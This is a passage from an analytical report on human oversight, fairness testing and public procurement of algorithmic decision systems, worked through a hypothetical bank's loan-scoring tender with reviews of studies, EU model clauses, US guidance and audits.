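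Showing officers the higher score raised the admission rate by only 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The officers were apparently not much swayed by an arbitrary difference between models. But the margin of error allows for a true effect of up to about one percentage point, which would be substantial because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score.

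This experiment tested whether scores influence people, not whether people catch errors, since no admission decision is objectively correct. Officers who ignore an arbitrary difference in scores might also ignore a useful warning. The officers had essays and recommendation letters to work from, so a caseworker with only a score and a few figures might rely on the score more.

Judges often depart from risk scores, with mixed results. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the tool's recommendation followed it 70% of the time. They released people who reoffended, and were too strict with people who would not have, about as often as without the tool. One reason may be that the tool was no better than the judges. An analysis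 of the same trial found that the tool's recommendations were needlessly harsh and led to more errors than judges made alone.

Overrides can also be unfair. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia were more lenient towards young defendants than the tool recommended, and harsher towards black defendants. Lee and colleagues describe a similar finding by Albright in Kentucky, where a reform based default bail decisions on risk scores. Judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for black defendants than for comparable white ones.

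Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges rely too heavily on these tools, and in Virginia the tool's influence declined over time. Their evidence is mostly American, and judges have more independence than most employees.

### Warnings about the AI's bias

If people don't notice that an AI is unfair, telling them might help. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, 48 Americans without legal training decided whether to grant parole. Each participant made decisions with only the prisoners' profiles, with AI advice, and with both AI advice and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in varying order. The researchers generated the charts from random numbers and balanced the advice so that it was right only half the time.

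The study measured bias as the gap between a participant's accuracy for black and white prisoners, or for men and women. The gaps were smallest with the chart, and the paper concludes that the chart made decisions fairer. But participants made different numbers of decisions under each condition, which affects the gaps. The last row of the table gives the average gap to expect from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time, roughly the participants' accuracy.

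| | No AI | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy gap by race, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected by chance, in points | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |

A participant who made eight decisions judged only four black and four white prisoners. Getting three right in one group and two in the other produces a gap of 25 percentage points. Chance usually produces smaller gaps over 32 decisions. The paper reports that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions, but the measured gaps are close to those that chance alone would produce. The study is therefore weak evidence that bias warnings work. Repeating it with the same number of decisions under each condition would test them much better.

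The warnings may have worked, but participants often misread them. They correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time. In the Joint Research Centre's larger experiment, a plain written warning and visible gender grades did not make professionals less likely to follow the discriminatory AI.

### Should organisations have to prove that oversight works?

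Ben Green, a US scholar who studies government algorithms, used such evidence to assess 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them, so oversight rules can make matters worse. The rules make a flawed system look acceptable because a person appears to be in charge, and they let vendors and senior officials pass the blame to front-line staff.

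Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to public agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If the bank had to meet this standard, it would have to show that caseworkers use their power to override effectively, because a job description that grants the power would not be enough.

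European writers have made similar demands while still supporting oversight. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should rigorously and continuously assess whether human control is effective, and warns that human control could otherwise make things worse for the people affected. The EDPS defines effective oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". By that definition, an organisation can't know its oversight is effective until it compares outcomes with and without it.

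The main reply to Green is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together* finds three arguments in the literature that human oversight makes AI fairer. People can reduce bias and error, they can be held accountable, unlike an AI system, and they can respond with empathy to someone's circumstances. For example, an applicant who has just lost her job may reasonably want to explain this to a person. The argument about bias and error depends on the kind of evidence Green considers weak, but the arguments about accountability and empathy could hold even if review left overall accuracy unchanged.

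Green's point about blame answers the argument from accountability well. A caseworker with 15 minutes and no access to the data is easy to blame, but holding her responsible does not fix the system. The argument from empathy is stronger, but it supports letting applicants talk to someone who can change the decision, and gives little support to a silent check of the file.

The bank should test oversight before launch and repeat the test afterwards. Oversight depends on the workload, the staff and the cases, so the first result may not predict how well it will work a year later. The bank could start with 400 past loans that the new system would refuse, 100 that borrowers repaid and 300 that they did not, and have caseworkers review them without knowing the outcomes. If the caseworkers reversed 40 refusals in the first group and 30 in the second, the bank would have measured reversal rates of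 40% and 10% instead of assuming them. The margins of error would be about ten percentage points for the first rate and three and a half for the second.

If a public bank presents human review as a safeguard, it should accept Green's burden of proof and provide evidence that the review works. While it gathers that evidence, the bank should still provide human review to applicants who request it, because their right to review does not depend on the caseworker's success rate.

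### Where review helped

Review has worked best where people knew something the software did not. Lee and colleagues describe research by Hao-Fei Cheng and others on a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between investigation rates for black and white children, but the staff's decisions narrowed it to 9 points. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, although they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

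Extra information helps only people who know how to use it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges were less likely to release defendants who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges more often jailed defendants with an address in another state, although this does little to predict whether someone will reoffend or miss a court date. The bank could check whether its caseworkers differ in the same way by comparing their recorded reasons for overrides with how the loans turned out.

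The self-employed applicant's case is well suited to review because the caseworker can check the recorded income against his bank statements. If he were refused because of an unfavourable combination of correctly recorded facts, she would have nothing to check and would probably do no better than the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

Reviewers may also need help finding the cases they should check. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova that Lee and colleagues cite, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. This is another reason for the software to alert staff to conflicting income records and include the relevant documents.

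## How are the requirements written into a purchase?

The bank's caseworker will get an alert about conflicting income records only if the bank has bought software that produces one. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that public bodies influence AI systems mainly through what they ask for when they buy, but often let suppliers decide how staff will work with the system. The researchers propose turning each principle into a requirement for how people and the system interact, and then into a clause.

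Buyers can write these requirements into a purchase as three types of clause. A mandatory requirement is something every bidder must offer, such as an override function. An evaluation criterion is scored to rank the bidders who meet the minimum, for example on how easily staff understand the system's explanations. An acceptance condition describes how the buyer will check the delivered system before using it. The same principle may need all three, because a bidder can promise an override function that turns out to be too slow or too hard to find.

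Abbasi and colleagues trace these clauses through six stages: needs assessment, tender, supplier evaluation, contract, acceptance test and monitoring. They derived the scheme from earlier literature and leave testing it to future work, so there is no evidence yet that buyers who follow it get better systems. The bank can still use it to spot principles without a clause and clauses without a test.

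### Needs assessment

Before writing a tender, the bank should record what its errors cost now, how much time caseworkers have for each refusal, and which fairness measure the head of lending and the credit committee have chosen. It should also decide where a person must keep the final say.

The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) advise buyers to examine their own data before they approach suppliers, and to fix any flaws or plan for them. In the loan example, this check could reveal that the bank's data feed misses second accounts. Buying a better model would not solve that problem, because its decisions would still be based on wrong incomes, even if the explanations of them were accurate.

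The guidelines also recommend an impact assessment with "go/no go" points at which the buyer can stop. The bank might decide not to buy if it cannot spare a caseworker for the three hours a day needed to review every refusal.

### Three requirements in the tender

The table turns one principle each for explanation, control and fairness into clauses. All the thresholds are invented, and a real bank would have to set its own.

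| | Explanation | Control | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Staff and applicants can find out what caused a refusal | A person can correct a result before it harms the applicant | People who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups |
| Mandatory requirement | For each refusal, the screen shows the three factors that lowered the score most, and the recorded value of each | A caseworker can override any result before the letter goes out. The system alerts her if declared and recorded incomes differ by more than 20%, and logs its result, her decision and her reason | The approval rates of good borrowers in the two groups differ by no more than five percentage points |
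| Evaluation criterion | How quickly caseworkers find a planted error with the help of the screen | How few steps an override takes | How far the supplier can narrow the gap in overall approval rates without losing accuracy |
| Acceptance condition | On 200 past refusals, improving the first factor named raises the score in at least 195 | On 100 test files, every override reaches the letter and the log, and every planted income conflict triggers an alert | On 1,000 past borrowers from each group who repaid, the measured gap is no more than 2.4 points |

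For the explanation test, the bank takes the first factor named in each explanation, replaces its value with one typical of approved applicants, and runs the application again. The contract should specify the size of this change. Under the points score described earlier, raising the self-employed applicant's recorded income by 10%, from €1,400 to €1,540, would not change his score, because the extra points start at €1,900. Raising it to a typical €2,400 would add 15 points.

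The pass mark of 195 allows for chance and for occasional unusual interactions between two factors. A system whose explanations pointed in the wrong direction for 5% of all refusals would have about a 6% chance of passing, compared with about 98% if the error rate were 1%. The test checks only the direction of a factor's effect, so a supplier could pass by naming a factor that barely matters. To prevent this, the bank can also change a factor that the explanation leaves out, and require the named factor to move the score further in, say, 180 of the 200 cases.

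The control test needs two parts, because the supplier is responsible for only one of them. The supplier must provide software in which overrides work, so the bank can fairly refuse delivery if a single override fails to reach the letter. Whether caseworkers notice errors also depends on their training and workload, which the bank controls. To test this, the bank could mix 20 files with planted errors into 80 correct refusals and give its caseworkers the usual 15 minutes per file, or 25 hours in total. It might start using the system only if they correct at least 14 of the errors and wrongly reverse no more than two of the correct refusals. If the caseworkers miss that standard but the software works, the bank should delay the launch and improve the training or the screen, but it would have weak grounds for withholding payment.

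The fairness test needs many more cases than the explanation test. Suppose the system approves about 90% of good borrowers. If the test includes 100 good borrowers from each group, the margin of error on the gap is about eight percentage points, which is more than the five-point tolerance. With 1,000 from each group, it falls to about 2.6 points. If the pass mark is then a measured gap of no more than 2.4 points, the bank has good reason to believe that the true gap in a system that passes is below five. But a system that treats both groups equally would still fail about 7% of the time because of an unlucky sample. The supplier bears that risk, so the contract could allow a second test on new cases.

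The bank should run this test itself. It may not be allowed to give the supplier sensitive data about group membership, and a supplier that had the test cases could adjust the model to pass. The cases include only people the bank has lent to before, so passing does not prove that the system treats other applicants equally.

### Scoring the bids

Buyers often score each bid on several criteria and add up the points. Suppose three suppliers quote the same price, and the bank gives accuracy 40% of the weight and each of the three requirements 20%.

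| | Weight | Supplier 1 | Supplier 2 | Supplier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Explanation | 20% | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Control | 20% | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Fairness | 20% | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Weighted total | | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

Supplier 1 wins, even though its system approves 93% of good borrowers in group A and only 81% in group B. If group B's good borrowers had the same chance as group A's, 288 more of them would get a loan each year. The weights make one point for accuracy worth two points for fairness, a trade-off that probably nobody at the bank meant to approve. A heavier weight for fairness would change the result here, but in another tender a larger lead in accuracy could still outweigh it.

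A five-point limit on the gap would exclude Supplier 1, and Supplier 2 would win. The case for a minimum level of human control is just as strong. High accuracy makes wrong refusals rarer, but it does not help an applicant who has been wrongly refused if the caseworker cannot change the decision. Nor does it help if a misleading explanation leads the caseworker to look for the error in the wrong place.

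Minimum conditions also have drawbacks. They treat a gap of 4.9 points very differently from one of 5.1, and if there are too many, it may be that no supplier meets them all. The UK guidelines warn against unnecessary burdens that keep small firms from bidding. The bank should therefore set each minimum at the level below which it would rather buy nothing, ask suppliers beforehand whether they can meet it, and award points only for what they offer beyond it.

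If the accuracy scale automatically gives the most accurate bidder ten points and the least accurate none, a difference of one percentage point could decide the tender, even if it is due to chance. It would be better to score the cost of each system's errors, using the bank's own figures of €2,000 for a bad loan and €400 for a wrong refusal, and to publish the scale in the tender.

These scores should come from tests, because a written bid mainly reflects the supplier's skill at writing bids. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) requires US federal agencies to test proposed systems before awarding a contract, as far as is practicable. When agencies evaluate a system independently, they must use data they have defined themselves. The vendor should not have access to these data, which should resemble the data in actual use as closely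 as possible. The bank could similarly test every bidder's system on the same past applications, kept hidden from the bidders.

### The EU's model clauses

Public buyers in the EU can use model clauses for buying AI. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published an updated set in March 2025, with one version for high-risk systems and a light version for others. Both are voluntary, and buyers attach them to a main contract. The clauses have become more useful because the AI Act was postponed, and until December 2027 the bank can hold its supplier to many of the Act's requirements only by contract. The same is true afterwards if the bank buys an older system that the Act exempts.

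The high-risk version is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). Article 6 requires the system to be transparent enough for the buyer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 7 closely follows the AI Act's list of what overseers must be able to do, including overriding an output and stopping the system. Article 14 requires the supplier to help the buyer give affected people a clear and meaningful explanation, and to supply the information needed to show how the system produced a particular output. The buyer may pass this information on to those people.

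But Article 14 is marked as optional. A bank that deleted every optional clause would still legally owe its applicants an explanation, but would lose the supplier's promise to help provide it. According to the article-by-article comparison in the Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the same duty is standard in the light version, where only the disclosure of source code and similar material is optional. The template for riskier systems therefore gives the buyer less help with explanations unless the buyer chooses to include the clause. The bank should keep the first two paragraphs of Article 14. It can more easily give up the third, on source code, because the code would not tell an applicant why the bank refused the loan.

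Other parts of the high-risk version favour the buyer. If the supplier has reason to think the system breaches the clauses, it must correct the system immediately. The buyer may carry out an audit once a year and after any substantial modification, and doesn't have to pay for the supplier's time if the audit finds a breach. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the supplier can't charge extra for the work these clauses require, including help with explanations.

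The eight annexes are meant to hold the details of each purchase. Annexes C and D list what the technical documents and instructions must contain, such as accuracy for particular groups and the measures used to test for discriminatory effects. The buyer has to supply most of the content of Annexes E to H.

| Annex | Subject | What the template provides | What the bank could add |
|---|---|---|---|
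| E | Transparency | A one-sentence request to describe the measures | The explanation clause and its test |
| F | Human oversight | A one-sentence request to describe the measures | The override, alert and logging clauses |
| G | Accuracy | "Describe here the required levels of accuracy" | The highest acceptable cost of errors, and results by group |
| H | Robustness and security | Two general paragraphs on errors and attacks | Tests with missing or faulty data |

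The template has no separate annex for fairness. Article 3 requires the supplier to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures, but the template does not specify a fairness metric or the largest gap allowed between groups. The bank could put its five-point limit in Annex G as a required level of accuracy for each group.

The clauses also give the supplier some decisions that the bank may want to make itself. Under Article 2, the supplier judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The supplier must also test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but the article doesn't specify who defines them. If the bank leaves this open, the supplier could set the metrics and thresholds for its own system.

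### Are the templates too empty?

Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar and the best-known critic of the clauses, argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the article on accuracy is "an empty shell" because it leaves all its substance to blank annexes. He had criticised the 2023 edition for the same fault and found that the 2025 update changed almost nothing.

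Sanchez-Graells expects buyers to fill the gaps by referring to technical standards, negotiating with the supplier, or asking bidders to propose their own terms. In each case someone other than the buyer writes the rules. Only a few highly skilled buyers could complete the annexes well, and they would have little need for a template. The others might believe that signing the clauses had dealt with the risks. He would prefer an independent authority that must approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them.

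His main criticism holds for the 2025 high-risk version. Annexes E, F and G contain only requests to the buyer, and Annex H contains little more. Annexes C and D have real content, but they mostly specify what the supplier must document rather than how well the system must perform. Two of his points from 2023 no longer apply. He objected that the light version had no default duty to correct faults, but its Article 9 now contains one. He also objected that the explanation clause concerned technical explanations, but Article 14 now calls for an explanation that is clear and meaningful to the person affected.

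The update may even have lowered the transparency requirement. The 2023 text that Sanchez-Graells quotes required a system transparent enough for the buyer to "reasonably understand the system's functioning". The 2025 text requires only that the buyer can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The newer wording matches the AI Act more closely, but a supplier could meet it with a good guide to interpreting the output, even if the buyer did not understand how the system produced it.

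Lawyers who advise companies are more favourable to open templates. Wall, in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, treats the two versions as a set of clauses from which buyers pick those that suit their risks. He thinks even the light version may be too much for software that drafts marketing texts, where the worst result is usually a poor campaign. Suppliers could also meet some requirements with security terms or certificates they already have. Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes that the parties must still supply much of the detail, but describes the clauses as a helpful reference for public and private buyers.

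Wall is right that one set of thresholds cannot suit every purchase. An error rate tolerable in a loan screener could be unacceptable in software that reads cancer scans. But this doesn't justify leaving the annexes blank. Sanchez-Graells suggests a library of well-developed options for each annex. Separate sets of sample clauses for credit scoring, hiring and benefit checks would keep the flexibility Wall wants. Until such a library exists, the bank should fill in its annexes before it publishes the tender, while several suppliers are competing for the contract and have a reason to accept the bank's terms.

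### Acceptance and what follows

Under the model clauses, delivery happens when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions and is ready for use. The clauses don't cover acceptance, payment or liability, which belong in the main contract. If the main contract doesn't cover acceptance either, the bank might have to pay for a system only because the supplier declared it finished.

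The bank's main contract should therefore state that the bank accepts the system only in writing and only after the system has passed the tests in the annexes. It should also specify what happens if the system fails, such as giving the supplier 60 days and two attempts to repair it, after which the bank could withdraw and recover its money. Each new attempt needs new test cases, because a supplier who knows which of the 200 explanations failed could repair only those and leave the fault in place elsewhere. The bank can require tests on its own computers with its own data feed, since the model clauses oblige the supplier to test the system in the buyer's environment on request.

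Abbasi and colleagues recommend running scenarios with representative users at this stage. In the loan example, these would be caseworkers who will use the system every day, including some with little experience of it. A demonstration by the supplier's staff would show that an override is possible, but not that a caseworker with 12 refusals to check can find it.

The bank can then base its monitoring on the acceptance conditions. The contract should let the bank repeat the tests after each update and at fixed intervals, and refuse an update that fails. M-25-22 encourages federal agencies to require something similar, including a return to the previous version if a new one doesn't perform well enough.

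### Other rules and standards for buyers

The instruments mostly list the subjects buyers should cover and leave buyers to set the pass marks. The UK guidelines advise buyers to make explainability a design criterion and to avoid black-box algorithms, partly because a buyer depends less on the supplier who built the system if other suppliers can understand it. They also suggest describing the problem in the tender and letting suppliers propose solutions. The bank can do this and still set a firm condition that explanations pass a test, because each supplier would remain free to offer a points score, an additive model or a black box.

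M-25-22 requires agencies to secure the right to monitor and evaluate a system regularly, for example every three or six months, but only encourages them to obtain documents that help explain the system. The memorandum defines explainability as the agency's ability to give evidence or reasons for an output, which doesn't guarantee that the person affected will receive them.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many US agencies, has added a standard contract clause on AI. The agency issued it before formal rulemaking, after taking in some public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It was due to take effect on 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The summer draft concerned purchases of large language models (Robles, 2026, *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further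 reforms*), so the clause may be of little use for a conventional loan model.

An earlier draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required systems to summarise the steps between input and output and to identify the sources they used. It would also have required "unbiased" AI, meaning AI that gives truthful and politically neutral answers. A system could meet that requirement and still refuse loans to good borrowers in one group more often than in another. If a supplier advertises compliance with US rules on unbiased AI, a European buyer should therefore also ask for results by group.

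IEEE 3119, a standard from an international association of engineers, concentrates on the buying process. It lists steps for defining the problem, preparing the tender, evaluating suppliers and their products, negotiating the contract and monitoring it, which closely match the stages used here. A buyer with no experience of AI could use the standard to organise the work, but would still have to decide how large a gap between groups to accept.

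### Purchases that never reach a tender

All these instruments work best when there is a formal purchase, but organisations often acquire AI without one. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities who worked on technology purchases or oversight. The cities bought AI under the same general rules they used for pencils and school buses, under which a purchase counts as risky mainly when it is expensive.

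In some of the cities, employees could use a city payment card to buy tools below a price limit without telling anyone else. Free services, trials and donations also escaped review. Johnson and colleagues recall that Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a gift. Cities made other purchases through contracts that another government had negotiated, often without adding terms on AI. Suppliers also added AI to software that cities already owned, and some suppliers refused to let cities switch it off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

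The paper concludes that most AI reaches city governments by such routes. Interviews with 19 people can't establish the share, and the sample leans towards large cities, which probably have more specialists than most cities. But the routes are well documented, and none depends on American law. An employee at the bank could pay €20 a month for a chatbot and ask it to summarise applications. If she began to follow its opinion on who would repay, the bank would be using an untested credit-scoring system that no one had decided to buy.

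Formal tenders had problems as well. Employees were often unsure how to interpret the figures suppliers gave them. One privacy specialist asked how her department could know whether a reported measure of accuracy was good. She and others wanted clear thresholds, which existing guidance deliberately leaves to each city. Some suppliers refused to report accuracy by demographic group. Cities usually had to sign a contract before they could use the system, and once harms appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One contract limited the city to five support calls.

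The bank can close the informal routes by requiring review based on what the software does, regardless of its price. Any software that could influence a decision about an applicant would need approval, including free tools and new functions in old software. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review of this kind. In one city, the review was part of a central purchasing system that every request had to go through, so staff were fairly confident they would catch new AI.

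The bank's contracts for software it already owns should require the supplier to announce new AI functions and keep them switched off until the bank has tested them. Under M-25-22, agencies should consider requiring such notice, but common commercial products in which AI is only one feature, such as word processors, are exempt. The bank shouldn't copy that exemption for software its lending staff use, because a feature that summarises documents could leave out a self-employed applicant's second account, as the data feed did.

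Reviewers also need the power to stop a purchase. In one city, policy required the IT director's approval, so she was able to reject a product when the supplier told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. In other cities reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had failed to meet the city's standards.

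## What can a buyer do when the supplier controls the model?

A bank that refuses every supplier with a secret model may have few products to choose from. If it buys a product with a secret model, it knows only which data it sends, which scores come back and what the supplier's documents contain. Each thing the supplier withholds makes a particular requirement harder to meet, whether explainability, human control or fairness.

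| What the supplier keeps | What the bank can't find out | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Features: the inputs the model actually uses, including those it calculates from others | Whether the recorded income counted, and in what form | Explanation: the caseworker doesn't know which record to check |
| Training data | Whether the model learned from enough borrowers like those in group B, and whether earlier loan officers treated them fairly | Fairness: the bank can measure a gap but can't trace its cause |
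| Objective: what the supplier trained the model to predict | Whether a high score means "will repay" or "will be profitable" | Human control: staff can't tell when the system works against the bank's purpose |
| Weights: the numbers inside the trained model | How the model combines its inputs | All three: the bank can't check an explanation against the calculation, repair the model or keep an old version |

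Suppliers' documents fill few of these gaps. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a questionnaire of 23 open questions that a coalition of US state and local governments asks AI suppliers to complete (*Disclosure or Marketing?*). Of 39 completed questionnaires, 22 contained little or nothing about training data. One supplier wrote only that its data were "collected with proprietary methods". 21 of the 39 contained no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. The suppliers were much better at describing what their products were for.

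The coalition publishes the answers in a searchable register, so suppliers partly treat them as advertising and may disclose more in private. Even so, a buyer shouldn't expect to learn from a questionnaire whether a system works.

### Adjusting the outputs

The bank can still change how it uses the scores without the supplier's help. An output adjustment alters scores or cut-offs to change the results for different groups, without changing the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such adjustments on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The college uses software to predict which new students will complete their programme in the allowed time, and advisers contact those who probably won't.

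The researchers couldn't experiment on the college's real system, so they trained a replica on the same records. They treated the replica as closed, making every adjustment without inspecting or retraining it. They measured the results on 42,138 records that they hadn't used to train the replica or set up the adjustments.

One of the six, called reject option, changes only uncertain predictions:

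1. Take the model's estimate of each student's chance of completing. A student above 50% counts as on track, and no adviser makes contact.
2. Treat every estimate between 40% and 60% as uncertain.
3. Name one group as disadvantaged. The researchers' version picks the smallest group.
4. Among the uncertain cases, mark everyone in the disadvantaged group as on track and everyone else as at risk. Leave all other predictions alone.

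International students were the smallest residency group. But the model already marked 91.6% of them as on track, compared with 75.6% of domestic students, so the adjustment widened the gap. The researchers then repeated the test, this time naming the group with the lower on-track rate as disadvantaged.

| | Before adjustment | Favouring the smaller group | Favouring the group with the lower rate |
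|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic students marked on track | 75.6% | 71.3% | 79.4% |
| International students marked on track | 91.6% | 92.1% | 88.1% |
| Gap, in points | 16 | 21 | 9 |
| Domestic students missed | 43.8% | 38.4% | 49.9% |
| International students missed | 56.3% | 58.2% | 46.2% |
| Predictions changed | | 1,141 | 1,579 |

"Missed" means the share of students who did not complete but whom the system had marked as on track, so no adviser would have called them. Giving a group more "good" predictions therefore does not necessarily favour it. The first version gave international students more of these predictions, and slightly more of those in difficulty got no help as a result. The second version brought the two groups much closer on every row, but the published rates imply that it missed roughly 500 more domestic students than the first and 280 fewer international ones.

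A second method was also built on the wrong assumption that the disadvantaged group would be a minority. It changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised the share it missed from 56.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers set it to favour domestic students instead, it changed no predictions, because its other steps relied on the same assumption.

The remaining four methods either had little effect or did a lot of damage. Two barely changed the gaps between groups. Another set a separate cut-off for each group so that about half of every group counted as on track. This made the groups nearly equal, but at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have had to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. The researchers chose the 50% target, and one closer to the college's usual rate would have been less disruptive.

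The last one aimed to recognise successful women and successful men equally often. It did so by marking almost everyone as on track, which raised the share of women missed from 56.1% to 83.7% and the share of men missed from 40.6% to 73.4%. McConvey and colleagues call this kind of result "fairness theatre": the figures on a manager's screen become more equal while the errors affecting people stay the same or get worse.

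They conclude that none of the six brought consistent gains, and that buyers can't detect a misdirected correction because purchasing rules keep them uninformed. The first conclusion follows from their results, but the second is too strong. They found the misdirected corrections by comparing predictions, group membership and later outcomes, all of which the college had. A buyer can therefore detect a harmful adjustment by counting both types of error for each group before and after it, though the buyer still can't find out why the model treated the groups differently in the first place.

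The study covered a single college and simulated the restrictions. The researchers don't know how closely their replica matches the real system, and they had to simplify several of the methods to run them without access to the model. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to other systems. But the mistake about group size can occur wherever the smaller group has better results.

At the bank, the group-size rule would happen to pick the right group, because group B is both smaller and less often approved. But an adjustment would do little for the self-employed applicant whose income the bank recorded wrongly. He might get the loan because of his group if his score were near the cut-off, but not if it were far below, and either way the wrong income would stay on file. As with separate cut-offs, the bank would need legal advice first. An output adjustment is best used as a temporary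 measure while someone looks for the cause of the gap.

### Seven stages and one secret search

An audit shows how far a buyer can get in that search. Analysts at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, look for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and send employers a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 entries from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy, and followed them through seven stages from the employer's request to the final choice.

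Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An audit that looked only at hires would have missed the inequality at the stages in between. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. For full-time jobs, the ratio was 0.758. Women did as well as men or slightly better for the lowest-paid jobs and for part-time ones.

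Galdón-Clavell could not determine the cause. TalentClue did not reveal how its search matches and ranks candidates, how it weighs signals, or whether it had tested the search for fairness. The agency also had no record of the candidates a search left out. Nobody at the agency would have seen it if the platform had ranked women lower or left them out.

However, the supplier was responsible for only part of the problem. The platform let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency didn't record who used those filters, what search terms they entered, or why they shortlisted some candidates and not others. It could have recorded its analysts' choices without TalentClue's help. A buyer that blames everything on the supplier's secrecy may overlook records it could keep itself.

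The audit has other gaps. The data did not include candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, so some of the difference in shortlisting may reflect their suitability for the jobs. Sex was missing from 24% of records. The agency doesn't systematically collect results after it hands over a shortlist, which also makes the reassuring hiring figure less certain. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluators, and works for Eticas, an organisation that does this kind of work. That interest doesn't change the ratios, but a buyer should consider it when weighing the recommendation.

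The most useful lesson for the bank is that its contract should entitle it to export complete records in a usable format. Each record should contain the application as the model received it, the score, the model version and the final decision. The export should include applications that the software filtered out or that applicants abandoned. With these records, the bank or an auditor can look for gaps at every stage without asking the supplier to reveal anything about the model.

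### How much access does an auditor need?

Someone has to run the system to find out what would have happened to an applicant with a different postcode, because exported records show only what did happen. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. The last column applies them to the gap between groups A and B.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could reveal at the bank |
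|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to enter cases and see the outputs | Whether changing only the postcode changes the decision |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | How close each refusal was to the cut-off, if the bank normally sees only "decline" |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights | Which combinations of inputs stand in for group membership, and whether a proposed repair works |
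| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the supplier's own test results | Whether the supplier had too few past loans from group B, and whether it already knew about the gap |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. The auditor can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, can't examine the system's parts separately, and may get misleading explanations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it produces evidence about how the actual system behaves.

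These two positions are compatible, and how much more access the bank needs depends on what it wants to find out. It can answer most of its questions from outside, such as whether good borrowers in both groups have the same chance of a loan, or whether the factor named in a refusal affects the score. Much of the case for white-box access comes from image and language models, whose possible inputs are practically endless, whereas a loan model with twenty inputs is far easier to explore.

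To find the cause of a gap, the bank needs information beyond the model itself. The weights would show that irregular income adds little to an applicant's score, but only the training data and the supplier's notes could show that the model was trained on almost no self-employed borrowers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that white-box access typically leaves out the training data, so a contract that promises "full access to the model" may not cover the most useful evidence.

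A right to audit may also achieve little. In earlier research cited by McConvey and colleagues, this happened because the systems were too complex for the buyer to understand and the supplier barely cooperated. The bank can reduce this risk by naming the auditor, the files and the response times in the contract, and by paying for an expert if it has none. It should also have a right it can exercise without the supplier's cooperation, which in practice means access to a test environment.

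A test environment is a separate copy of the system that runs the same version as the live one and affects no real applicants. The bank can enter altered applications there as often as it likes. The copy has to change when the live system does, so every output should carry a version number and the supplier should announce each new version in advance. The bank can then run the same cases through the old and new versions and see whose results differ. Without notice, it might spend weeks studying its applicants to explain a shift in results that came from a change to the model.

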